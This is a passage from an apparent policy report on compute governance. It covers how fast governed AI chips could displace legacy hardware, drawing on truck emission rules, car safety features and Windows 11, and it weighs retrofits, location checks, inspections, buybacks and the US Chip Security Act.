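Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, whose analysis Stavins reviews, found that environmental regulation raised the average age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. They mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions, perhaps because new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. Maloney and Brady, using different data, concluded that the delay in retiring old plants had harmed the environment. The evidence that exempting old equipment prolongs its life is therefore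 stronger than the evidence that doing so increases pollution.

The rules also affected how much companies used each plant. From 1977, new coal plants had to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust but are expensive to run. An econometric study by Stanton confirmed that utilities responded by shifting production to older plants without scrubbers. Data-centre operators could shift work much more easily, since sending a computing job to a different machine takes little effort. If governed chips were slower or needed frequent licence renewals, their share of the work could be well below their share of the installed base.

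A major modification could bring an old plant under the new standards, so owners had a reason to avoid improvements, including ones that would have saved fuel. They also fought long legal disputes over whether work counted as maintenance or modification. A chip rule could cause similar problems if it treated a legacy server as new whenever its owner moved it or replaced some of its parts, and the owner might leave the server where it was.

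Stavins expects exemptions to do the most harm where equipment lasts longest. AI chips have much shorter working lives than power plants, so exempting old chips should do less harm. He suggests replacing the exemptions with a limit on total pollution from old and new plants, as Congress did for sulphur dioxide in 1990. A comparable rule for AI would limit how much ungoverned compute each owner could have, regardless of when they bought it.

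### Buying ahead of the deadline

If people know a rule will make new equipment more expensive or less convenient, they can buy before it takes effect. The best-studied example is the 2007 US emission standard for heavy truck engines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which finalised the standard in 2001, expected it to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Industry analysts and manufacturers predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on trucks that could cost well over $100,000.

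In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (2017), Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015 to look for unexplained changes around the deadline. Their model predicted sales from economic output and the oil price, with adjustments for the year and the season. They estimated that buyers bought 4,452 extra trucks a month in the seven months before the deadline and 5,226 fewer a month in the seven months after. Average sales were 14,367 a month. The extra purchases add up to 31,164 trucks, the same total as in the version published in 2018, where they also estimated up to $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes.

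These numbers are uncertain. The monthly estimate of extra purchases ranges from 2,248 to 7,376 depending on how many months the model treats as affected. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins treat July 2007 as the deadline, but Heavy Duty Trucking's *2007 truck market* (2007) describes buyers moving purchases from 2007 into 2006, and Heavy Duty Trucking's *The pre buy ride* reports that sales in May 2007 were already 51% below those of a year earlier. Because the model gives each year its own average, it could miss much of a boom that lasted through 2006. It would also tend to make a rise in the first half of 2007 match a fall in the second, so that match is weak evidence that buyers only changed the timing of their purchases.

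Industry analysts estimate that buyers bought about 55,000 trucks early, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The two estimates equal roughly two to four months of average sales. If AI companies bought two to four months' worth of chips early while total compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, the legacy stock would be 19–36% larger when governed chips first shipped. Coverage would then take two to four months longer to reach each level.

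Chip buyers might want to do more than that, because some would object to the mechanism itself and not only to its cost. But they might not be able to buy so many chips early. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins assume that truck makers could easily increase production, whereas TSMC's most advanced production lines are already running at or near capacity. Buyers who wanted extra legacy chips would mostly have to outbid one another, although Nvidia could increase the supply by making an old design for longer.

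A long notice period doesn't necessarily make early buying worse. Truck buyers had about six years' notice of the 2007 rules, but most early purchases came towards the end of that period, since a truck bought years before it was needed would have earned little extra. Chips lose value faster than trucks, so buying them years ahead would be even less attractive. *Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets* found from Swedish registration records that seven months' notice of a tax change was enough for households and companies to bring forward purchases of high-emission cars. Most of these purchases were only moved earlier, but some would not otherwise have happened.

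#### Why some deadlines caused no rush

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong response to the truck standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010. But *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation* (Lam and Bausell, 2007) found that US and Canadian production of heavy trucks rose by 20–23% in the six months before the 2002 deadline. The 2007 standard was the most expensive to meet, and it often required technology that trucking companies hadn't used before, so they may have bought older models partly because they trusted them more. A governance mechanism would also be unfamiliar, and data-centre owners would worry about false alarms and shutdowns. Public trials before the deadline could reduce the incentive to buy early.

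A rule can even cause buyers to wait for the new equipment. An analyst in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental group says no evidence of truck prebuys* explains that 2014 trucks averaged about 7.5 miles per gallon, compared with 6.2 for earlier ones. A truck covering 100,000 miles would save about 2,900 gallons of fuel a year, which easily justified a price increase of around $6,000. Buyers of AI chips would have a similar reason to wait if the mechanism arrived with a generation that improved on the last as much as Blackwell improved on Hopper. If it arrived in a minor annual update, they would have more reason to stock up on the previous model.

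Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest reducing early buying by phasing in standards gradually or rewarding companies that comply early. Rewards look better for AI chips, because a gradual phase-in would let manufacturers keep selling ungoverned chips while the stock was growing fast. Those extra chips could easily outnumber the early purchases that a phase-in would prevent.

### How long safety features take to spread

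The US Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which insurers fund, estimates how many cars have each safety feature. Its *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) combines lists of each model's features with registration records going back to 1976. It then fits a statistical curve to past adoption and extends it forward, using the rates at which cars left the road in the past.

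| Feature | First offered (model year) | Requirement for new cars | Share of registered cars in 2023 | Forecast to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | Law, from September 2011 | 80% | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | Law, from May 2018 | 57% | 2040 |
| Automatic front braking | 2006 | Voluntary commitment, by September 2022 | 28% | 2045 |

The stability-control figures are slightly too high because they include cars that only offered the feature as an option. In all three cases, reaching 95% takes 22 or 23 years from the date of the requirement, even though many cars already had the feature on that date. The forecasts have been reasonably good so far. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* describes an earlier forecast that 24% of cars would have automatic front braking in 2023, slightly below the later estimate of 28%.

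Automatic braking shows how far the installed base can fall behind new sales. Twenty carmakers promised to put it in nearly all their new vehicles, and the share of new models with it as standard equipment rose from 6% in 2015 to 78% in 2023, but only 28% of the cars on the road had it. A voluntary agreement among chip designers could change new production just as thoroughly, but the installed base would lag in the same way.

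That delay would be much shorter for AI chips. HLDI forecasts that the share of cars without stability control will fall from 20% in 2023 to 5% in 2034, and that the share without a rear camera will fall from 43% to 5% by 2040. Both shares fall by about 12% a year. The next table compares this with the share of AI compute in legacy chips, assuming every new chip has the mechanism.

| Installed base | Yearly fall in the share without the feature | Time from zero to 95% coverage |
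|---|---|---|
| US cars | 12% | 24 years |
| AI compute growing 2.6 times a year, no retirement | 62% | 3.1 years |
| AI compute growing 1.2 times a year, 5% retirement | 21% | 13 years |
| AI compute not growing, 10% retirement | 10% | 28 years |

The main reason for the difference is growth. HLDI assumes new-car registrations will rise by 0.7% a year, while sales of AI compute have been more than doubling every year. A new AI chip also usually provides more compute than an older one, whereas a new car still counts as one car. The average American car is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, while most AI compute is less than two years old. But if the growth of AI compute stopped, a mechanism could take longer to spread than a rear camera.

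Installing a feature doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, reports that drivers had left front crash prevention on in 93% of cars observed at dealerships, in both 2018 and 2024. For systems that correct a car drifting out of its lane, the figure rose from 51% in 2018 to 87% in 2024. Some chip owners would have a much stronger reason to turn off a governance mechanism than most drivers have to turn off a feature that protects them, so a regulator would have to check that the mechanism still worked, not just count the chips that shipped with it.

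### Windows 11 and the TPM 2.0 chip

Windows 11 is the closest parallel to a chip mandate because it requires security hardware. Microsoft released it in October 2021 for PCs with a fairly recent main processor and a TPM 2.0, a small security processor that stores secret keys and helps verify that nobody has altered the startup software. Owners of other PCs could stay on Windows 10 or buy a new machine. Many stayed, since PCs were improving slowly and older ones could still handle ordinary office work and web browsing.

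| Date | Windows 11 | Windows 10 | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 34.9% | 61.8% | StatCounter |
| October 2025 | Over 55% | 41.7% | StatCounter |
| January 2026 | 62.4% | 35.8% | StatCounter |
| February 2026 | 72.8% | 26.3% | StatCounter |
| Mid-2026 | 78.8% | 16.9% | Lansweeper |

StatCounter estimates these shares from visits to websites. The table's figures come from heise online's *Windows 10*, Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind* and Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026). Lansweeper, whose figures appear in *Des millions d'utilisateurs continuent d'utiliser Windows 10 sans patchs de sécurité*, has a different sample because it makes software that companies use to track their computers. Month-to-month changes are unreliable. Actual usage is unlikely to have shifted by ten percentage points in a single month in early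 2026, and TweakTown points out in *Windows 11 market share slips, users retreat back to Windows 10* that only Microsoft knows the true numbers.

Windows 11 ran on about a third of Windows PCs after three years and took almost four to reach half. In October 2026, five years after its release, its share was only a little over 70%, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026). By comparison, Nvidia's recent chip generations each reached half of the company's installed compute in about one year.

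The fastest growth came around 14 October 2025, when normal support for Windows 10 ended and PCs without extended support stopped receiving security updates. But Microsoft offered extended updates, first until 2026 and then until 2027. *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a reader poll in which 68% said they would stay on Windows 10 through 2027. Readers of a Windows news site who answer a poll aren't typical users, but the extension gave people less reason to switch. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that migration was slowing, even though the average Windows 10 machine had about three times as many known security flaws as a Windows 11 machine.

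Price did more than risk to make users upgrade. In October, *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) attributed a new wave of upgrades mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10. WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) reported a record high for Windows 11 in September, after Windows 10 had held steady in August. A government that wanted owners to give up old chips might similarly do better with a charge that rises every year than with a warning. It should also expect pressure to postpone any cutoff date while many people still depend on the old equipment.

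Windows 11's share understates the share of PCs with a TPM 2.0. Microsoft had required the chip in new PC models since July 2016, five years before Windows 11, so many PCs still running Windows 10 had one. Their owners could upgrade for free, but some chose not to for reasons unrelated to hardware, such as avoiding Microsoft's AI features. Because manufacturers had installed the chip years earlier, many PCs in use already had it when Microsoft made it a requirement for Windows 11. CNAS's advice to build governance features into AI chips before deciding whether to use them follows the same logic.

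The slow adoption of Windows 11 is a poor guide to how quickly governed AI chips would spread under present conditions. Someone with a working PC rarely needs a second one, whereas AI companies keep buying chips because they are short of compute. Regulators would also deal with far fewer owners, since a few companies own most AI compute while PCs belong to hundreds of millions of people and businesses. But if growth slowed, the two cases would be much more similar. In the slow-growth case described earlier, governed chips take three years to reach half of the installed base, only slightly less time than Windows 11 took.

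## Governing chips that are already in use

New silicon takes two to four years to reach its first buyers, but governments can act sooner on chips already in data centres. They can require new software, attach equipment, inspect the building or pay the owner to give up the chip. Any of these would bring part of the legacy stock, which was more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, under some control. But engineers didn't design those chips to resist tampering by their owners, so the quickest measures depend most on the owner's cooperation.

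### Firmware and software updates

Manufacturers can write firmware that adds governance functions to chips they have already sold. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* predicts that basic location checks, operating licences and signed reports about a chip's work could be ready within months, though without strong security. An update can only use the circuits a chip already has, and someone has to install it. Manufacturers can press owners to install it by making later software depend on it, but owners can keep using the older software, as V100 owners can with Nvidia's programming tools.

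Chips of an existing design are easier to govern if they haven't shipped yet, because the manufacturer can load the firmware before shipping them. CNAS proposed using this method to give exported chips an early form of operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. It saw this as an extra precaution for sales that the government already planned to allow in places with a high risk of smuggling.

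Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that monitors GPUs without any change to the chip. According to Nvidia, a small program on the server sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service. The software also supports attestation, which is signed evidence that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, on Blackwell and Rubin chips but not on Hopper chips, which it can only monitor. At the end of 2025, the software could therefore have run on about 98% of the compute Nvidia had sold since 2022, and provided signed evidence for 64% of it.

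When Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, it was optional. Nvidia said at the time that the software only read data and couldn't change how a GPU worked, so it couldn't shut down a smuggled chip. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, as part of what it called an expansion of its export compliance programmes. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a little over 1% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, and a smaller share of the total shipped to date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date, no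 list of chips and no penalty for refusing.

Smugglers wouldn't install this software, but it could still expose smuggling by showing which chips have stopped reporting. If every buyer had to run it, nobody would need a site visit to notice a shortfall like the 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed. Someone would still have to investigate, because chips that are broken or in storage don't report either. The rule also doesn't cover buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as the universities and research institutes that C4ADS identified as a direct route into China.

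### Location checks by signal delay

A location check times a chip's reply to a trusted server to set an upper limit on the distance between them. Satellite positioning won't work because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that a software-only version is feasible in the near future and would probably cost under $1 million.

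*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared tracking methods by accuracy, security, ease of repetition, and how well outsiders could verify the results. They preferred signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over inventory software, inspections by mail or video, and other ways of locating chips. Signal checks cost less than inspections and are easier to scale as the number of chips grows.

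CSET concludes that such a system could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks its serious shortcomings have received too little attention. IAPS's lower figure covers a simple software system. CSET's version also needs inspectors and an organisation to track where each chip is supposed to be, which probably explains much of the difference.

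That record is essential because a chip's location is useful only if somebody knows where the chip should be. CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times the chip changes hands. This could be the chip's designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls. To avoid conflicts of interest, an independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers. CNAS (2025) had already suggested that BIS could require companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would supply much of the record.

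Signal delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures reported by Voltgrid News. Light travels 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so a check that precise needs a server very near the data centre and a chip that replies almost instantly. Most export checks can tolerate much larger errors. Hanoi, for example, is a little under 150 kilometres from China, so a chip that answers a server in the city within 0.9 milliseconds must be on the Vietnamese side of the border or very close to it. But delay measurements cannot reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip. Voltgrid News also reports that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location.

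Another option is to check that machines stay together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly contact their neighbours, so that a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This doesn't show where the machines are, but it could reveal a theft from a large site without an outside server. It would be less useful if the smuggler owned the entire site.

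### Added devices and sealed enclosures

A security processor installed in place of a server's network card could record or restrict traffic between machines. It would be well suited to enforcing rules on large training runs, because these depend on fast links between many chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting those links so that only approved groups of chips can connect.

A processor in the network card would miss traffic that stays within a rack, because the GPUs in a modern rack are linked directly. But one rack can't do much training by frontier standards. A rack of 72 B200s has the computing power of 180 H100s and could complete about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in three months, a tenth of the EU threshold. Anyone who wanted to train a larger model in that time would have to send data between racks, where the processor could detect it.

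Scher and Thiergart's paper puts the time needed at 1 to 3 years, while *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* quotes 2 to 4 years for deploying retrofitted parts if integration goes smoothly. A small workforce could install the parts. Nvidia's 4 million Hoppers would fill about 500,000 eight-GPU servers, and 200 technicians who each refitted ten servers a day could finish in a year. It would be harder to design a part that works in many kinds of server and that rival governments trust. Projects to build one received about $4 million in November 2024, and engineers demonstrated an early prototype that month, but the blog post found no active project by early 2026.

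An owner might also remove the device. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows permanent signs of being opened, would at least make the removal detectable. CNAS considers this level of protection sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. At least one start-up, Tamper Sec, is developing physical protection that technicians can add to existing servers, and another, Earendil, is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it.

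Seals are awkward to use in working data centres because technicians open servers to replace fans, cables and memory, and each repair would need a witness or a new seal. A seal can also only reveal tampering that happens after it is applied, so inspectors would first have to check that nobody had already altered the chip. An unbroken seal also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

### Inspecting sites and checking customers

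Inspection needs no new technology and works on chips from any designer, including Google's TPUs and Huawei's processors. An inspector can choose serial numbers from a list and ask to see those chips. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the chance of finding at least one gap in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

At Megaspeed, where about 37% of the chips were unaccounted for, an inspector who checked ten chips would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding one. The number of chips to check hardly depends on the size of the site, so a small team could inspect very large data centres. The inspector needs to choose the chips at short notice, or the owner could bring in other chips to replace the missing ones.

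Counting chips doesn't show how the owner uses them. To find that out, inspectors need power readings, network records or the cloud company's customer accounts. None of these methods, including counting, works at a site that inspectors haven't found.

Rules about customers can reach legacy chips quickly. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after the bureau announced it. Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 750 H100s under the official formula, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. Because the rule regulates the service and not the sale of the chip, it applies to existing chips of any type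 within three months. But it depends on data centres identifying their customers honestly, and a Chinese company could hide behind a foreign intermediary.

### Licensing and buying back legacy chips

A government could require owners to register each legacy chip and hold a licence to operate it. Without an enforcement mechanism in the chip, the licence would be only a legal document, like a vehicle registration, and the government would have to rely on inspections. Large cloud companies would probably comply because they have too much to lose, but the owners regulators most want to find are also the most likely to ignore the rule.

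Buying chips back removes them from use. The table shows the estimated cost of buying back each older Nvidia generation at the resale prices Cao and colleagues found in March 2026.

| Generation | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Resale price of one chip | Cost of buying all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 80,000 | $60 | $40 million |
| Ampere | 0.5–0.8 million | $1,900 | $3–5 billion |
| Hopper | About 4 million | $18,500 | $74 billion |

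These are minimum figures. The Ampere price is for the smaller version of the A100, and owners would ask for much more once they knew a government wanted every chip. Still, buying back the oldest chips would be cheap, and those are the chips a small group could most easily afford. Buying all the Hoppers would cost about 7% of a year's spending on AI infrastructure. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* calls scrapping all older chips very expensive but possibly the only option if a policy needs strong guarantees about nearly all AI hardware.

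Waiting to buy the legacy chips makes each one cheaper but raises the total cost, because their number is growing faster than their price is falling. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and the price of compute falls by a third a year, the cost of buying all of them grows about 1.7-fold a year.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would allow software, firmware, hardware or physical security methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which methods count. Lawmakers have roughly doubled the bill's deadlines since May 2025.

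| Step | Deadline in May 2025 | Deadline in March 2026 | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting tampering and suspected diversion | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

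At 2.6-fold annual growth, setting the first deadline at a year instead of 180 days would leave about 60% more compute without a mechanism when the rule begins, if exports grow as fast as total compute and Commerce uses all the time allowed. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections might be predictable, which would give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

The bill mostly doesn't reach chips already sold. Its requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. An August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) more explicitly requires the mechanism before any of these happens. A chip that has been in the same Malaysian data centre since 2025 would apparently not need the mechanism until its owner sold or moved it, and chips in the United States would not need it. If past shares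 hold, only about 18% of new compute goes to countries other than the United States and China, so the bill could never bring a large part of the world's compute under a mechanism. Its coverage would be enough to enforce export controls but not to monitor training worldwide.

The bill also doesn't require a way to switch chips off. The CAIS Action Fund's advocacy page, *The Chip Security Act*, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips as a physicist, had planned a stronger bill in 2025. Reuters reported that it would have tracked chips and stopped unlicensed ones from starting up.

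#### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's response was "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the magazine's report of 12 November and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't answer the magazine's questions.

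Foster's account is second-hand, and he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia's actions since then support him on feasibility. Less than three weeks after the interview, it announced that it would require neoclouds to use its location software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays as well as data from the server. The bill requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, and an audit can satisfy it, so it's hard to see how compliance could be impossible.

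A fairer criticism is that these methods are untested. Monitoring 100,000 GPUs for willing customers is very different from finding chips whose owners want to hide them, and nobody has published a large-scale trial of finding hidden chips. CSET's proposal to let companies try several methods before BIS chooses one would help provide the missing evidence.

#### Its status in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Politico reported that Scott had not signalled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*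 (2026).

Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures are likely to become law if they stay in it. But Congress might drop them, as it did a similar measure in 2025 after lobbying by Nvidia. The deadlines could also differ from those in the March version, because negotiators had not yet released the final text.

### Staged deployment

No single measure is both quick to deploy and secure, so a government can start with quick ones and add more secure ones later. CNAS recommends firmware first, then tamper-evident hardware, then tamper-proof chips that need fewer inspections. The next table applies this approach to a decision made in December 2026.

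| Measure | Chips reached | Likely timing | Whom it can constrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, inspections and customer checks | All chips at known sites | 2027 | Owners with a business to protect |
| Software monitoring and location checks | Mainly Hopper and later Nvidia chips | 2027 | Careless or small-scale smugglers |
| Added processors and seals | Chips at major data centres | About 2029–2034 | Owners who accept inspectors |
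| Mechanisms in new silicon | New chips only | First shipments in late 2028–2030 | Owners who actively attack the mechanism, if the design is good enough |

The dates for added processors and seals come from *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* and include the time needed to develop tamper-evident hardware. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, governed new chips could reach 90% of the installed base between 2031 and 2033 even without retrofits, so retrofits on that schedule would do little to raise coverage sooner.

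Retrofits could still greatly reduce the amount of ungoverned compute. If governed chips first ship in January 2029, the legacy stock would be about 264 million H100-equivalents. If the five largest American owners still have 71% of it and retrofit every chip, 77 million H100-equivalents would remain ungoverned, as if governed chips had started shipping 15 months earlier. It therefore makes sense to start with major data centres, even though this leaves the scattered owners, who are harder to supervise, until last.

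CNAS also proposes matching the protection to the risk. The Commerce Department could allow chips with basic firmware protection into low-risk countries but require stronger hardware protection elsewhere, and relax the limits as designs withstand attacks by official testers. CNAS suggests a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's chips. Testers could start immediately, and their findings would come in time to improve the next generation.

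The later stages may never arrive. A government with a location system in place may feel less pressure to pay for anything better, and companies will argue that the existing system is enough. The Chip Security Act already shows signs of this. The May 2025 version would have required the Commerce Department to mandate any stronger mechanisms it judged appropriate, but the March 2026 version only allowed it to do so.

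### Incentives to replace or retrofit

Access to new chips is currently the strongest incentive available, because chips are scarce and offering access costs the government almost nothing. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped customers get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". Nvidia already uses its bargaining power in similar ways. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. Faisal relays a separate report that neoclouds must give Nvidia their customer lists before it allocates them any chips.

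A seller or regulator could withhold new chips until the buyer installs monitoring on all the chips it already owns. This wouldn't affect owners who don't plan to buy more, and buyers would have less reason to comply if supply caught up with demand or new chips stopped improving much.

Governments can also offer companies wider markets. CNAS proposes export commitments that could include a promise not to extend controls to more countries, or easier sales to lower-risk customers in China. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that governments would roll back existing controls without extremely high confidence in the mechanism. A promise not to add new controls is more believable, but worth less to the companies.

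Trade-ins would give owners a discount on governed chips in return for legacy ones. Gruenspecht's result for payments to scrap old cars suggests that this could work. The discount would have to at least match the old chip's resale value, about $18,500 for an H100, and the manufacturer would have to destroy the chip rather than resell it. In a shortage, destroying working chips would raise rental prices and encourage other owners to keep theirs. It might be better to move the traded-in chips to a supervised data centre, where they could keep earning money.

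An end date costs the government less, since owners bear the loss. It would have to come early to matter, because cloud companies already withdraw most chips after seven to nine years. Governments would face the same pressure to postpone it as Microsoft did with Windows 10. Enforcing it would also require inspectors, and some owners might sell their chips just before the date to buyers in countries without the rule.

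An annual fee on legacy chips would be more flexible. At March 2026 rental prices, an H100 rented out for 70% of the year earns about $11,000 more than it costs to run, so only a fee above that amount would make the owner switch it off. A much smaller fee could persuade the owner to accept a retrofit, if the government waived the fee for retrofitted chips.
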